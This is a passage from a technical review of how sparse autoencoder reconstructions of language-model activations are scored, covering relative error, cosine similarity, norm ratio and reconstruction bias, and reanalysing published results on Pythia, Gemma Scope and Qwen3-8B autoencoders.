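Reconstructing an activation as the zero vector always gives a relative error e of exactly 1. A reconstruction that points in the right direction but is too short has an error of at most 1, while the error of one that is too long has no upper limit. For example, a reconstruction in the right direction has an e of 0.5 at half the right length and 1 at twice the right length. The standard autoencoder in the previous section whose reconstructions were 9.5 times the right length on some tokens would have an e of at least 8.5 on those tokens.

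This asymmetry favours small reconstructions. A reconstruction of full length at a right angle to the activation has an e of 1.41, while a zero vector has an e of 1, so an autoencoder that has found no useful direction scores better by returning zero. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes the same effect in forecasting, where a flat forecast of zero has an error of 100% and can beat a serious forecast whose error is above 100%. Helgerth and Christmann cite earlier warnings that fitting a model with only this kind of relative error can bias its estimates, and that one should also count the error relative to the prediction.

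A loss is ratio-symmetric if overestimating by some factor gives the same loss as underestimating by that factor. The symmetric percentage error in *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* has this property. For vectors, it becomes 2‖x − x̂‖/(‖x‖ + ‖x̂‖), which divides the error by the average of the lengths of x and x̂.

| Reconstruction | Relative error e | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|
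| zero vector | 1 | 2 |
| x/10 | 0.9 | 1.64 |
| x/2 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| x | 0 | 0 |
| 2x | 1 | 0.67 |
| 10x | 9 | 1.64 |

The symmetric version cannot exceed 2, so very short activations no longer dominate the average. But it gives the zero vector the same score as −x, which has the right length but the opposite direction. That seems too harsh on the zero vector, since adding nothing is usually a smaller mistake than adding the opposite. Symmetry is also not always desirable. Helgerth and Christmann note that a bank loses more by making a bad loan than by refusing a good one. For an autoencoder, the right balance depends on how errors in length affect the model that receives the reconstruction.

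For an activation x, the reconstructions 0 and 2x both have a relative error of 1, although 2x keeps the direction of x exactly and the zero vector loses it.

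## Splitting the error into angle and length

A reconstruction's relative error e depends only on its angle to the activation and its length relative to the activation's. Knowing how much each contributes is useful because rescaling a reconstruction can correct its length but not its direction. How the error divides between angle and length depends on which length counts as correct, and that is not obvious when the reconstruction points slightly the wrong way.

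### The identity

The squared distance between two vectors is ‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2x·x̂. Dividing by ‖x‖² gives e² on the left and 1 + ρ² for the first two terms on the right. Since x·x̂ = c‖x‖‖x̂‖ and ‖x̂‖ = ρ‖x‖, the last term becomes 2ρc:

e² = 1 + ρ² − 2ρc

This is the law of cosines for a triangle with sides 1, ρ and e. For the activation (3, 4) and the reconstruction (3, 3), ρ² is 18/25 = 0.72 and ρc is 21/25 = 0.84. So e² = 1 + 0.72 − 1.68 = 0.04, and e is 0.2, as before.

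The identity holds for each token, but not for averages of c and ρ. Suppose one reconstruction has half the right length, another has one and a half times the right length, and both point in the right direction. The average c and the average ρ are both 1, and putting these into the identity gives an error of zero, but e² is 0.25 for each token. A paper's average error therefore can't be calculated from its average cosine and average norm ratio.

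### Two ways to divide the error

One way to divide e² compares the reconstruction's length with the activation's true length:

e² = (1 − ρ)² + 2ρ(1 − c)

The true-length split divides the squared error into a length part, (1 − ρ)², and an angle part, 2ρ(1 − c). The length part is the error that would remain if the direction were perfect. In the angle part, 2(1 − c) is the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling both to norm 1. Multiplying it by ρ makes an error of direction count for less when the reconstruction is short.

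The other way, the best-length split, compares the reconstruction's length with the best length for its direction:

e² = sin²θ + (ρ − c)²

With ‖x‖ as the unit of length, the perpendicular from the tip of x to the line through x̂ has length sin θ and meets the line at a distance c from the origin. The tip of x̂ lies on the same line at a distance ρ from the origin, so it is |ρ − c| from the foot of the perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared relative error is sin²θ + (ρ − c)². Rescaling x̂ can remove (ρ − c)² but not sin²θ, which equals 1 − c².

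Both expressions expand to 1 + ρ² − 2ρc, so both are correct, but they divide the error between angle and length differently.

| c | ρ | e² | Length part, true-length split | Length part, best-length split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.01 (5%) |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.01 (5%) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 (25%) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 (33%) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.40 | 1.00 (71%) | 1.21 (86%) |
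| 1 | 0.564 | 0.19 | 0.19 (100%) | 0.19 (100%) |

When the cosine c is 0.5 and the reconstruction is half the right length, a third of the squared error is due to length under one split and none of it under the other. A percentage of error "due to magnitude" therefore means little without the split used to compute it. The difference between the splits shrinks as the direction improves and disappears when c = 1.

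The best-length split better shows how much rescaling could reduce the error. It also explains the earlier estimate that H-SAE's reconstructions on Gemma-4 might be about 0.6 or 1.3 times the right length. The unexplained variance exceeded sin²θ by about 0.11, so ρ would differ from c by about 0.33. The true-length split is more useful for checking whether the reconstruction preserves the activation's length, which could matter, for instance, if a later computation in the model depends on that length.

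### Why an imperfect direction favours a shorter reconstruction

For a fixed angle with c ≥ 0, e² = 1 + ρ² − 2ρc is smallest when ρ = c, where its derivative with respect to ρ, 2ρ − 2c, is zero. If c is negative, the best reconstruction in that direction is the zero vector, because ρ cannot be negative.

For example, suppose the activation is (10, 0) and the reconstruction is 25.8° off, so that c = 0.9. At the activation's full length of 10, the reconstruction is (9, 4.36). It falls 1 short along the activation and adds 4.36 at right angles to it, so the squared error is 1 + 19 = 20, or 0.20 relative to the activation's squared norm of 100. Shortening the reconstruction to length 9 gives (8.1, 3.92). The shortfall along the activation grows to 1.9, but the perpendicular part shrinks to 3.92, so the squared error falls to 3.6 + 15.4 = 19, or 0.19.

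A reconstruction as long as the input has a relative squared error of 2(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity. At the best length, the error is 1 − c², which is lower by (1 − c)².

| Cosine c, also the best ρ | e² at the best length | e² at full length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
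| 0.95 | 0.0975 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.0199 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

When the cosine is high, the penalty for full length is small, but so is the benefit of restoring it. Since e² rises equally on both sides of ρ = c, lengthening a short reconstruction to full length lowers the error only if ρ was below 2c − 1. That threshold is 0.8 for c = 0.9, and for a cosine of 0.5 or less, restoring full length never lowers the error. A longer vector may still lead to better model predictions, even when its squared error is higher.

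Two reconstructions of (10, 0) can have the same error for different reasons. The reconstruction (8.1, 3.92) has c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9, while (5.64, 0) has the correct direction but a norm ratio of only 0.564. Both have e² = 0.19, so neither mean squared error nor relative error distinguishes them. Multiplying (5.64, 0) by about 1.77 gives (10, 0), but no rescaling improves (8.1, 3.92). Judged by norm ratio alone, both are too short, but only (5.64, 0) is shorter than the length that minimizes the error for its direction.

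### The relative reconstruction bias

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the relative reconstruction bias γ, the number that minimizes mean squared error when all reconstructions are divided by it. If γ = 0.8, the reconstructions are systematically too short, and dividing them by 0.8 would lengthen them by a quarter.

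To derive a formula, write s for 1/γ, and E for the average over tokens. The error after rescaling is

E‖sx̂ − x‖² = s² E‖x̂‖² − 2s E[x̂·x] + E‖x‖²

This is a quadratic in s. Its derivative is zero at s = E[x̂·x] / E‖x̂‖², and so

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

For a single token, the numerator is ρ²‖x‖² and the denominator is ρc‖x‖², so γ = ρ/c. The bias is 1 exactly when ρ = c. The length part of the best-length split is then c²(γ − 1)². Of the two reconstructions of (10, 0), (8.1, 3.92) has γ = 1 and (5.64, 0) has γ = 0.564. In the unresolved H-SAE case, γ would be about 0.65 if the reconstructions were too short and 1.35 if they were too long, so publishing γ would have shown which was true.

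A norm ratio below 1 is therefore not by itself evidence of a fault in length. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make the same point for whole datasets. Using the identity for squared distance, they rewrite γ in terms of quantities that most training code already records:

γ = 2E‖x̂‖² / (E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖²)

Setting γ to 1 gives E‖x̂‖² = E‖x‖² − E‖x − x̂‖², so an unbiased autoencoder that makes any errors returns vectors with a smaller mean squared norm than its inputs. For one token this becomes ρ² = 1 − e², so an unbiased reconstruction with e² = 0.19 has a norm ratio of √0.81 = 0.9.

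The definition is easy to get wrong, and the paper thanks Sam Marks for finding an error in an earlier derivation of γ. A natural alternative is to find the multiple of x closest to x̂, instead of the multiple of x̂ closest to x. For one token, this gives ρc instead of ρ/c. With c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.9, ρc is 0.81, which suggests severe shortening even though no other length would reduce the error. For ρc to equal 1, the norm ratio would have to be 1.11, making the reconstruction longer than the activation.

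Unlike c, ρ and e, the published form of γ gives more weight to tokens with longer activations, because both of its averages contain squared norms. For example, a sample might contain 99 tokens of norm 10 with c = 0.9 and ρ = 0.63 (so ρ/c = 0.7), and one token of norm 1,000 with c and ρ both equal to 0.999. The published formula gives γ = 0.998, which hides the shortening of 99% of the tokens. Replacing the two averages with those of ρ² and ρc, which is equivalent to first scaling every activation to norm 1, gives 0.705. This version is safer than averaging ρ/c over tokens, since ρ/c becomes very large for any token whose cosine is close to zero.

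Opposite length errors can also partly cancel in γ. If all tokens have the same norm and cosine, but ρ/c is 0.8 for half of them and 1.2 for the other half, γ is 1.04. This is close to the ideal value, although no token's reconstruction has the right length.

### Shrinkage from an L1 penalty

The fault that γ was meant to detect comes from the way researchers trained the first sparse autoencoders for language models. The standard training loss adds an L1 penalty to the squared error:

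loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the coefficient of feature i, never negative, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is to make most coefficients zero, but the penalty also pulls down those that should stay active. The resulting underestimate is known as shrinkage, or feature suppression.

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, work through the simplest case. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with true strength g, and the autoencoder gives it the coefficient a. With the loss above, training minimises (g − a)² + λa, whose derivative is zero at

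a = g − λ/2

With λ = 2, a feature of strength 10 gets a coefficient of 9, which gives a loss of 1 + 18 = 19, compared with 20 for a coefficient of 10. A feature of strength 2 gets a coefficient of 1, and one of strength 0.8 gets zero. The penalty subtracts 1 from each strength, stopping at zero, so weak features lose a larger share. How often a feature occurs doesn't affect the amount subtracted in this model.

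Subtracting a constant from each coefficient also changes the direction of the reconstruction when features differ in strength. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features of strengths 10 and 2, and the autoencoder gives them coefficients of 9 and 1. Then ρ is 0.888, c is 0.996 and γ is 0.891. Dividing the reconstruction by γ raises the coefficients to 10.1 and 1.12, so the strong feature is now slightly too large while the weak one is still far too small. The squared error falls from 0.0192 to 0.0075, and the 39% that remains is an error of angle. Shrinkage can therefore cause errors in both angle and length, and γ measures only the part that rescaling the whole reconstruction could correct. The penalty also does not act on the learned bias b, so it pulls reconstructions towards b instead of towards zero, and a large bias can keep ρ near 1 even when every coefficient is too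 small.

Wright and Sharkey measured the effect in autoencoders with 2,048 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. Their loss function divided the squared error by the 512 dimensions, so the predicted reduction in each coefficient is 512λ/2, or about 0.51 with their λ of 0.002. They then tried to reverse the effect. They added a scaling factor for each feature, froze the encoder, which decides when features are active, and trained the scaling factors and the decoder without the penalty. The table gives the average norm ratio before and after this training.

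| Layer | Active features per token | Average ρ before | Average ρ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mean squared error fell by about 9%. In layers 3 to 5, roughly half of the shortfall in length remained, which Wright and Sharkey suggest may be due to features missing from the encoder and other errors that the decoder cannot correct. That fits the rule ρ = c, because a missing feature leaves the reconstruction pointing slightly the wrong way. With the penalty gone, training would have lengthened the reconstructions if that lowered the squared error, so the norm ratio of 0.93 in layer 5 is probably close to the best length for those directions. If so, the bias γ before the repair was about 0.87/0.93, or 0.93, and the raw norm ratio overstated the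 shrinkage by almost a factor of two.

Layer 6 is harder to interpret. It had the largest mean squared error of the six, yet its average norm ratio was 1.00 even with the penalty. An average ratio can be 1 when some reconstructions are too long and others too short, so this does not rule out shrinkage there.

The repaired features in layer 5 partly confirmed the one-feature model. Weaker features needed larger scaling factors, with a correlation of −0.71 between the factor and the logarithm of the feature's strength, while the absolute amount added back was almost unrelated to strength (−0.08). Both results are expected if the penalty subtracts a constant. But the factor was also larger for features that were active more often (a correlation of 0.79), which the model did not predict.

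Some shortening is not caused by the penalty. Wright and Sharkey distinguish suppression from regression dilution, a statistical effect in which noise in the input of a linear regression lowers the fitted coefficient. They expect it to affect rare features most, because interference from other features makes up more of a rare feature's apparent activity. The optimum ρ = c arises similarly, because least squares gives a whole signal less weight when part of it is wrong.

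### Measurements for standard and newer autoencoders

In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed an autoencoder that avoids shrinkage by using a "gate" to select which features are active and a separate calculation to estimate how strong they are. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer reduces the strengths. An additional loss term penalizes the error in reconstructing the activation from the gate's own values, which trains the gate to select useful features.

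γ was about 1 for gated autoencoders and below 1 for standard ones, both on neuron activations from a one-layer model and on several layers of Pythia-2.8B. For standard autoencoders, γ fell further at higher values of λ, which make the features sparser.

Fixing the length accounted for only a small part of the improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a standard autoencoder for the one-layer model, froze its encoder and decoder directions, and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each feature's strength. This removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the loss recovered in the substitution test, leaving a large gap to the gated design. They conclude that the gated design also learns better directions. This matters for interpreting γ because an L1 penalty can also worsen an autoencoder's directions, which correcting the lengths does not fix.

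*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) suggests that shrinkage may lead standard autoencoders to learn different kinds of features from TopK autoencoders, which could help explain why the two types respond differently to further training. It also offers a simpler hypothesis, that standard autoencoders reconstruct less accurately.

Most newer designs have no penalty on the size of coefficients. TopK doesn't need one, and neither does BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes. The medical autoencoders of O'Neill and colleagues use JumpReLU, a threshold activation, with a penalty that depends on how many features are active. Raising an active feature's coefficient doesn't change that number, so the penalty doesn't push the coefficient down.

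The value of γ should be close to 1 for all of these. If multiplying every reconstruction by 1.1 reduced the squared error, training could make that change by adjusting the encoder, the decoder and the bias, with no penalty to discourage it. As expected, O'Neill and colleagues found values near 1 for *Gemma Scope* and for their own autoencoders, which had between about 16,000 and a million features. A value near 1 for the whole dataset does not guarantee the right length for every group of tokens. Naihin and Stambler found a 9.5-fold overshoot that affected only the quarter of tokens with the largest norms.

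Some recent work still treats any norm ratio below 1 as shrinkage. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) compare TopK with their own AEN-SAE, which restores the L1 penalty but lowers it for features that are often strongly active, and adds a small penalty on the squares of the coefficients. They measure shrinkage as the average length of the reconstructions divided by that of the activations, where length is the sum of the absolute coordinates instead of the Euclidean norm.

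The first two columns below are the values they report for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with about 128 active features per token. The third is the norm ratio of an unbiased reconstruction, √(1 − e²), taking the unexplained variance as an estimate of e². The last is a rough estimate of γ from these figures.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Reported length ratio | Unbiased ratio | Estimated γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
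| TopK | 0.904 | 0.954 | 0.951 | 1.00 |
| AEN-SAE | 0.854 | 0.876 | 0.924 | 0.95 |

On these estimates, TopK shows no shrinkage. Its reconstructions are 5% shorter than the inputs, as expected from an unbiased autoencoder of that accuracy. AEN-SAE's reconstructions are about 5% too short, not 12%. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their design eliminates the shrinkage due to the L1 penalty, but the proof assumes that the penalty on genuine features goes to zero. In the version they trained, each feature's penalty has a minimum above zero, and they acknowledge that some shrinkage remains.

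They also report that a plain L1 penalty shortens reconstructions by up to 25% with about 22 active features. Much of that shortening would probably occur without a penalty. Their TopK autoencoders explain 0.68 of the variance with 16 active features and 0.76 with 32, which correspond to unbiased length ratios of 0.82 and 0.87. An autoencoder with equally good directions and no shrinkage from a penalty would therefore still produce reconstructions about 13% to 18% shorter than the inputs.

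These estimates are rough, partly because of the different definition of length and partly because variance explained measures activations from their mean, while the length ratio measures them from zero. If the mean is large, e² is smaller than the unexplained variance, and the unbiased ratio is closer to 1 than the table suggests. The difference can be large. In synthetic data whose features all share a strong common direction, Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK autoencoder explained only 0.47 of the variance but had a length ratio of 0.996. Correcting for this in Pythia would increase the estimated shrinkage for AEN-SAE and could reveal some in TopK. Computing γ directly from the vectors would make these estimates unnecessary.

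### Reading the three numbers together

The table shows typical combinations of c, ρ and γ = ρ/c for a single token. Its interpretations apply to a whole dataset only if the tokens have similar values, so all three quantities are worth computing separately for short, ordinary and very long activations.

| c | ρ | γ | e² | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.02 | almost none |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.10 | too short: shrinkage, or a mistake in restoring the scale; dividing by γ repairs most of it |
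| 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 0.19 | too long; dividing by γ repairs most of it |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.36 | wrong direction only; the short length is the best one for that direction |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.40 | wrong direction, at the activation's true length; shortening would lower the squared error |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | wrong direction and also too short; rescaling repairs only the length |
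| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | almost nothing reconstructed, despite a perfect γ |
| −0.20 | 0.50 | −2.50 | 1.45 | points away from the activation; a zero vector would be better |

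## What per-token measures have shown that variance explained hid

Few works report variance explained, cosine similarity and relative error for the same autoencoders. The clearest published disagreement between them is in a comparison of three language models of different sizes. The largest model's reconstructions score best on variance explained but worst on both per-token measures.

### Three Pythia models

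In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, Ohagwu trained TopK autoencoders on activations from a layer about halfway through Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 32 times as many dictionary directions as the activation has coordinates. Ohagwu trained each one on 10 million tokens and scored it on 200 new sequences of 256 tokens.

The table gives the results with eight active features per token. The last column is the rise in the model's loss in the substitution test, as a percentage of its normal loss.

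| Model | Variance explained | Average c | Average e | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 73% |

The unexplained share of the variance falls from 19% in the smallest model to only 4% in the largest. Yet the largest model's average error is 57% of the activation's length, and its average cosine similarity corresponds to an angle of 36°.

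Ohagwu attributes the gap to the denominator of variance explained. A second set of runs, on the smallest and largest models at the same setting, produced almost the same scores. The totals used to compute the scores are available for these runs.

| Per token | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 43.7 | 161.3 | 3.7 |
| Squared distance from the mean | 226.7 | 4,131.1 | 18.2 |
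| Unexplained share | 0.193 | 0.039 | 0.2 |

The squared error nearly quadruples, but the variance it is divided by grows 18-fold, so the unexplained share falls by a factor of five.

The variance in the 410M model must come mainly from long activations that the autoencoder reconstructs unusually well. If every activation were instead 4.3 times as long, which would multiply the variance by 18, the larger denominator would improve relative error as much as the larger variance improves variance explained, and the two measures would not separate.

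The published averages confirm this. In the second set of runs, the average e for the 410M model is 0.576, so the average e² is at least 0.33. The pooled error, which weights each token's e² by its squared norm, is at most 0.039, because the total squared norm is never smaller than the total squared distance from the mean. Weighting tokens equally therefore gives an error at least 8.5 times as large as weighting them by squared norm. For the 70M model, the ratio is at least 1.3.

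The variance is also concentrated in very few directions, as it usually is when a model has massive activations. Ohagwu computed the participation ratio, a measure of how many directions share the variance. It is 4.0 at the middle layer of the 70M model and 1.18 at the middle layer of the 410M model. A ratio of 1.18 implies that a single direction holds between 85% and 92% of the variance.

At the early layers Ohagwu tested, the ratios are 52 and 112, and variance explained does not conflict with the model's loss. Among autoencoders with the same number of active features, the correlation between variance explained and how well the reconstructions preserve the loss is +0.35 at the early layers and −0.94 at the middle ones. With only two models, the size of these correlations means little, but their signs fit the explanation.

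### Angle or length?

The averages also allow a rough check on the kind of error. If every token's reconstruction had the average cosine, c, and the best length for its direction, the relative error would be √(1 − c²).

| Model | √(1 − c²) at the average c | Reported average e |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.517 | 0.506 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.588 | 0.574 |

The reported errors are all about 2% lower than these values. This suggests that nearly all the error is angular, and that rescaling the reconstructions would barely reduce it.

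The average relative error can be lower than √(1 − c²) at the average cosine. The formula gives the minimum error only for a single token, and the average of these minimums falls when cosines vary between tokens. This variation could also hide errors in the reconstructions' length. Suppose half the tokens in the 410M model had a cosine of 0.95 and the other half 0.668, which gives the reported average of 0.809. The smallest possible errors would be 0.31 and 0.74, which average 0.53. The reported error of 0.574 would then leave room for reconstructions to miss their best length by about 0.2 of the activation's length. The norm ratios of individual tokens would show whether they do.

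### Other sparsity levels and longer training

Ohagwu repeated the comparison with more active features. Each cell gives the values for the 70M, 160M and 410M models, in that order.

| Active features | Variance explained | Average c | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.855 / 0.924 / 0.968 | 0.893 / 0.908 / 0.883 | 42% / 46% / 47% |
| 32 | 0.891 / 0.938 / 0.974 | 0.920 / 0.932 / 0.919 | 27% / 30% / 28% |
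| 64 | 0.922 / 0.951 / 0.979 | 0.944 / 0.934 / 0.901 | 16% / 19% / 19% |

At every sparsity level, the 410M model has the highest variance explained but the lowest cosine similarity, although at 32 features its cosine similarity is only 0.001 below that of the 70M model.

The cosine is not always a better guide to the loss than variance explained. Ohagwu writes that cosine, relative error and loss all show worse reconstructions for larger models. With eight features, this holds for the 410M model but not the 160M model, which has a better cosine and relative error than the 70M model but a larger rise in loss. The cosine and the loss also rank those two models differently at 16 and 32 features. Loss is itself difficult to compare across models, because each percentage is relative to that model's own normal loss.

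In the 410M model, going from 32 to 64 active features lowers the average cosine from 0.919 to 0.901, a 22% increase in 1 − c, while variance explained improves and the rise in loss shrinks from 28% to 19%. The lower cosine is odd, because more active features should not make typical reconstructions worse. Chance variation in training may be the cause, since Ohagwu used one random seed per setting.

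The evidence about loss is also weak because the confidence intervals overlap at every sparsity level in the three-model comparison. With eight features, the 95% interval for the rise in loss is 52% to 77% for the 70M model and 60% to 91% for the 410M model. These intervals cover only the choice of test sequences, not differences between training runs. The relative errors look steadier across the two sets of runs, at 0.506 and 0.509 for the 70M model and 0.574 and 0.576 for the 410M model. The gap of about 0.07 between the models is far larger than the differences between the sets.

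Short training is a bigger problem. In the autoencoders with eight active features, only 12% to 15% of each dictionary's directions were ever active on the test text. The larger dictionaries had more directions to train on the same 10 million tokens, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Ohagwu later retrained two of the autoencoders with 32 active features on 100 million tokens, and one with eight on 50 million.

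| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Directions ever active | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, 32 features | 10 million | 62% | 27% |
| 70M, 32 features | 100 million | 95% | 10% |
| 410M, 32 features | 10 million | 50% | 29% |
| 410M, 32 features | 100 million | 94% | 8% |
| 70M, 8 features | 10 million | 13% | 66% |
| 70M, 8 features | 50 million | 44% | 33% |

With 32 features, longer training reversed the order of the two models. With eight features, where the original gap was widest, Ohagwu retrained only the smaller model. Retraining halved its rise in loss but increased its variance explained only from 0.807 to 0.863.

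Ohagwu gives no cosines or relative errors for the retrained autoencoders, so it is unclear whether the 410M model's activations are harder to reconstruct or its autoencoders only needed more training. The warning about variance explained holds either way, because one autoencoder scored 0.961 on it with an average error of 57%.

### When cosine and relative error must agree

Cosine and relative error agree closely in Zaher and colleagues' study of the 844 *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. Of these, 312 are for the 26 layers of the smaller Gemma 2 model and 532 are for the 42 layers of the larger. They used the cosine distance, 1 − c, to check that tokens with unusual norms were not distorting their trimmed averages of e². The cosine distance lies between 0 and 2, so no single token can dominate its average.

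The two measures ranked the autoencoders similarly within each layer and showed the same trend across layers. In the larger model, error rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle, dipped, and climbed sharply at the end. The pattern was the same on web text and Wikipedia articles.

Agreement of this kind follows from the geometry whenever reconstructions have nearly the best length for their direction. In that case e² ≈ 1 − c². Writing d for the cosine distance 1 − c, this becomes

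e² ≈ 2d − d²

For a single token, the error increases with cosine distance, up to a right angle. When the measures are averaged over tokens, the d² term can reverse the ranking of two autoencoders, but only if they are almost tied. Suppose one autoencoder has a cosine of 0.9 on every token, and another has a cosine of 1 on half the tokens and 0.79 on the other half. The first has the lower average cosine distance (0.100 against 0.105), but the second has the lower average e² (0.188 against 0.190).

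This works even if the reconstruction's length is not exact, because missing the best length by a tenth of the activation's length adds only 0.01 to e². The *Gemma Scope* autoencoders probably produce reconstructions close enough to the best length, since their reconstruction bias γ is about 1.

The agreement therefore adds little independent evidence about how accurate the reconstructions are. It does address the concern about unusual norms, and it is some evidence that lengths are about right across all 68 layers. If one autoencoder's reconstructions were typically 40% too long, its cosine distance would stay the same, but at a cosine of 0.9 its e² would rise from 0.19 to 0.32. It would then rank much worse by e² but not by cosine distance. But because of the trimming, this evidence may not cover massive activations.

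Variance explained can also agree with the cosine when the autoencoders share a layer. It then divides every autoencoder's error by the same total variance, so the denominator cannot change their order. Among Ohagwu's twelve autoencoders, the rank correlation between variance explained and cosine is 1 for the four on the 70M model, 1 for those on the 160M model and 0.8 for those on the 410M model, but only 0.09 across all twelve.

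*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) measures reconstruction by mean squared error for 610 autoencoders from seven families. To test whether that choice affects the rankings, it computes the rank correlation of mean squared error with variance explained and with cosine similarity. These correlations are easiest to interpret one layer at a time, because in a ranking that mixes layers or models, mean squared error also reflects the norm of the activations.

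### Reconstructions 9.5 times too long

Even a large error in a reconstruction's length would leave its cosine similarity unchanged, and Naihin and Stambler report what looks like an extreme case of such an error. Their standard autoencoder for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B has 65,536 features, with about 80 active per token, and was trained on 500 million tokens. It explains 0.770 of the variance, averaged over three training runs whose values differed by only about 0.0002.

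For one of those runs, they divided the tokens into four equal groups by the norm of the activation minus the autoencoder's bias. The last column of the table gives the results for one of their cosine-scored autoencoders, which limit how much the norm affects the choice of active features.

| Tokens | Variance explained, standard | Variance explained, cosine-scored |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 0.738 | 0.733 |
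| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Longest quarter | −183.5 | 0.252 |
| All tokens, as reported | 0.770 | 0.771 |

In the longest quarter, the standard autoencoder's reconstructions are 9.5 times as long as the activations. Since the cosine is never above 1, the identity for e² gives

e ≥ |1 − ρ|

so a norm ratio of 9.5 means a relative error of at least 8.5. At this length, the direction hardly matters: e is 8.5 if the direction is perfect and 10.5 if it is exactly opposite. If the overshoot applies to the whole quarter, the average relative error over all tokens is at least 2.1, even with perfect reconstructions everywhere else. Anyone who computed that average would have noticed the problem at once.

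But variance explained should have revealed it too. If every reconstruction in the longest quarter of activations is 9.5 times too long, each squared error there is at least 8.5² ≈ 72 times the activation's squared norm. The longest quarter holds at least a quarter of the total squared norm, so the total squared error is at least 72/4 = 18 times the total squared norm. The total variance is no larger than the total squared norm, so variance explained over all tokens could be at most 1 − 18 = −17, not 0.770.

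### Can both figures be right?

Naihin and Stambler explain the apparent conflict in a footnote. The score for each quarter divides by the variance within that quarter. The variance within the longest quarter is small compared with that of the whole dataset, so even a large error there adds only modestly to the overall score.

The reported figures limit how large the variation within the longest quarter can be. An overall score of 0.770 means that the total squared error is 23% of the total variance. The squared error in the longest quarter is 184.5 times the variation within that quarter, and it cannot exceed the total squared error. The variation within the quarter is therefore at most 0.23/184.5, or about 0.12%, of the total variance.

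The longest quarter of the vectors would have to be almost identical. That is implausible, since this quarter covers half a million tokens of ordinary text out of the two million that Naihin and Stambler set aside for evaluation. Even if it were true, the conflict would remain, because the vectors would also have almost the same norm, and an average overshoot of 9.5 would again produce an error many times larger than the total variance.

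The longest quarter's score of −183.5 is evidence against another explanation, that a few massive activations are reconstructed well and supply nearly all the variance. The 9.5 would then be an average dominated by the quarter's shorter activations, and the overall score could still be high. But the massive activations also belong to the longest quarter, so they would raise the variance within it and make its score high too.

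The sample seems to contain massive activations. Naihin and Stambler report that the features found only in the standard dictionary fire on activations with an average norm of 9,689, which is 48 times the average over all sampled tokens. The overall average is therefore about 200, as it would be if, for example, 1% of tokens had norm 10,000 and the rest had norm 100. In that case, the quarter of tokens with the largest norms would account for more than 90% of the total variance, but the footnote's argument holds only if that quarter accounts for almost none.

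The method of averaging does not explain the conflict either. Naihin and Stambler describe variance explained as "computed per token and aggregated", which could mean they averaged one score per token. The overall figure would then be the average of the four quarters' scores, −45. An overall figure of 0.770 would require a score of about 0.80 in the longest quarter.

The overall and quarterly figures therefore cannot come from both the same tokens and the same formula. The overall score probably leaves out some or all of the massive activations, while the quarterly scores include them. For their overall metrics, Naihin and Stambler follow SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues exclude special tokens such as the one that starts a text. Massive activations often fall on the first token, but excluding special tokens might not be enough to remove them in a Qwen model. When Delisle and Tan left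 out the first position, the share of variance along the direction with the most variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Other figures in the paper also suggest that it computes variance explained in more than one way. One table gives scores of 0.723 and 0.726 for two autoencoders trained on 50 million tokens. Another experiment gives at least 0.97 for what appear to be the same two autoencoders, since their accuracies on a classification test (0.530 and 0.648) are the same in both places. Including massive activations that an autoencoder reconstructs well could produce such a difference.

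The paper's appendix on the quarterly scores adds neither a formula nor a count of the tokens used. It reports a norm ratio of about 1.0 for the cosine-scored autoencoders in the longest quarter, but a figure in the main text gives 0.55.

### What the quarterly figures support

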